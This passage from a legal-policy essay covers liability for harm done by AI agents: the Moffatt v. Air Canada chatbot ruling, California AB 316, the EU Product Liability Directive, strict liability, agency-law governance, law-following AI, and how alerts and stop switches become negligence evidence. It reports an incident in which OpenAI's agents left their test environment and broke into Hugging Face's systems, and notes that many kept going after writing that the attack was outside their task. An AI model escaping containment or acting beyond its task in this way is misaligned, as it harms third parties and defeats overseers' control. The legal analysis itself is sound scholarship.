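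Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything there. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

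The reasoning is persuasive, but it covers a limited range of cases. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, in which a company carelessly gives someone false information and that person reasonably relies on it. Moffatt was a customer, and the chatbot gave him information but took no action on its own. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Fowler could have made a similar argument about OpenAI's promise that Operator would ask before buying, but Hugging Face could not, because it did not rely on anything OpenAI's agents told it.

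### California's ban on one defence

California has since written a similar principle into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies to civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST cites the law to prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents.

The law removes a defence without creating a new kind of claim, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. A defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law therefore rules out Matthias's conclusion as a defence but still allows his second step. A company can't argue that "the agent did it", but it can argue that nobody could have predicted that the agent would do it. Those two arguments are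 very close, and judges will have to distinguish them. The law does not affect criminal cases, as Alston & Bird point out.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union has gone further for consumers. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and a maker can be liable without proof of carelessness. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

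The new rules also help people who can't examine how the product works. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

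Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for professional purposes. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim. Fowler could not recover $31.43 for eggs, because an unwanted purchase is a purely financial loss. Neither the retailer with the merged customer records nor Hugging Face could use the directive.

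A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of them. It covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. If a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. They could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A European company in Hugging Face's position must therefore rely on national rules on fault, which vary by country.

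### Strict liability for developers

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying the most advanced systems as abnormally dangerous, as they do blasting. The developer would then pay for the resulting harm however careful it had been. Under that rule, Hugging Face would have had to prove only what the agents did in July and what it lost.

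Some disasters would be too large for any company to pay for, so the prospect of liability would not deter them properly. Weil's answer is to award extra damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running such a risk. In simplified form:

**extra damages = (chance of disaster × loss from disaster) ÷ chance of a smaller accident that reaches court**

Suppose a kind of test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a 1 in 20 chance of causing a smaller accident that ends in a lawsuit. The expected loss from disaster is $10 million per test. Since one test in 20 leads to a lawsuit, developers would have to pay $200 million in extra damages per lawsuit to bear the full cost of the risk.

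Nobody knows the first of those probabilities, and a jury's guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. That is a serious objection to the extra damages. Supporters can reply that current law in effect sets the figure at zero, which is probably a worse guess.

Critics of strict liability say that it would make developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and so discourage useful products. Weil replies that a careful developer would have fewer accidents and pay less. Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would never think to demand, such as better training methods, whereas negligence only requires a developer to take the care a court considers reasonable. Weil's reply is strong for a test like ExploitGym, where the developer controls nearly everything. It is weaker when a deployer has removed the developer's safeguards, and in that case a fair rule would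 let the developer recover some of the cost from the deployer.

### Governance through agency law

Kolt's proposal is less about who pays. He starts with the example of an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, must tell its user what it is doing, or may hand some of the work to others. Agency law has developed answers for human representatives over centuries, based on duties to follow instructions sensibly, keep the principal informed and act loyally. Kolt uses that law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong with AI agents. He then argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support three principles, which he calls inclusivity, visibility and liability.

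Kolt uses agency law as a guide for designers and regulators, so his approach doesn't depend on that law applying to software. It may not apply, because the standard American statement of the law, which Kolt quotes, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent "consents" to act for the principal. A program can't consent or owe loyalty. Kolt also agrees that the law's usual methods of enforcement may fail with software. His approach is most useful for cases like Fowler's eggs, where the question is what the user meant. It is less useful to an outsider like Hugging Face, which was neither the agents' principal nor their customer.

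### Duties for the agents themselves

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on AI agents themselves. Developers would design agents to obey a broad range of laws and refuse illegal instructions, as a good employee would. The law could impose these duties without giving agents rights or making them legal persons. Vicarious liability could then apply, because an agent that broke the law would have committed a wrong for which someone else could be held liable.

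A duty seems empty if the party that owes it can't pay damages or go to prison. Companies might also present the agent as the guilty party. The proposal's supporters can answer that the duty sets a standard for testing agents before deployment, and that the law can enforce this standard against the people who build and use them. A government could, for example, refuse to buy agents that fail such tests.

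The July break-in shows how difficult it would be to build a law-following agent. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but carried on. A law-following agent would have to respect such a limit even when its training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, and nobody can yet guarantee this. Until somebody can, duties for agents would work best alongside liability for developers.

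### How alerts and switches become evidence

Under today's negligence law, a company's records of alerts and stops can decide a case. Judge Learned Hand explained why in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. The man who was supposed to look after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

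**B < P × L**

An alert is evidence about P because it gave the company reason to think harm was more likely. A working stop switch is evidence about B because it shows that the company could easily have stopped the agent. In the earlier example of an internal test, a responder should pause the test when the chance of harm reaches about 1%, so a company that let it run above that chance would be negligent. A company without a switch would have to explain why it didn't build one.

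A claimant could cite OpenAI's records of the 27 June alert, which showed that the agents were leaving their test environment, and of the early July shutdown, which showed that the company could stop them. OpenAI might reply that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), however, an appeals court held that a bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. Other courts have been reluctant to combine employees' knowledge in this way when an offence requires specific intent. Actual knowledge matters less in a negligence case, because a company is also liable for what it should have known.

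Records can also help a court divide a loss between two companies. Suppose the ferry company from the earlier example sued its supplier over the new harness, which had caused 310 wrong refunds. The supplier would point to the bank's message at 10:05, which the duty manager dismissed 15 minutes later. If the agent made its mistakes at a steady rate, about 240 of the 310 came after that message. The bank later cut the agent off in two minutes, so the supplier could argue that the ferry company should bear most of the loss.

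American courts generally don't accept repairs or other improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would therefore not prove that it was careless in June. A claimant might still be able to mention the rule if OpenAI denied that such a procedure had been possible.

### Will companies stop writing things down?

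A company may prefer not to receive alerts if ignoring one could lose it a lawsuit. Ordinary data breaches provide good evidence of this. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people who respond to breaches. They found that lawyers often direct breach investigations so that the findings stay confidential, and sometimes tell investigators not to write a report. Victims then have less evidence, and the company's engineers may never learn what went wrong.

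Companies also have reasons to keep records. Cohen and colleagues advise them to document every decision to weaken a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. A company that destroys evidence after it expects a lawsuit risks a penalty, and a judge may let the jury assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company. But these rules do little about records that were never made. A company has reason to document its careful approval of a test, but it may be safer if an engineer's doubts about that test are never written down.

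Public reports are at even greater risk. LASST took much of its account of the break-in from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's findings, which OpenAI had helped make possible. A lawyer at the next company to lose control of its agents could reasonably advise it to publish less. Legislators could counter this by requiring developers to keep a minimum deployment record and letting courts presume fault if it is missing, which would make an incomplete record riskier for a company than an embarrassing one. Under the EU's new directive, courts similarly presume a defect when a maker withholds evidence.
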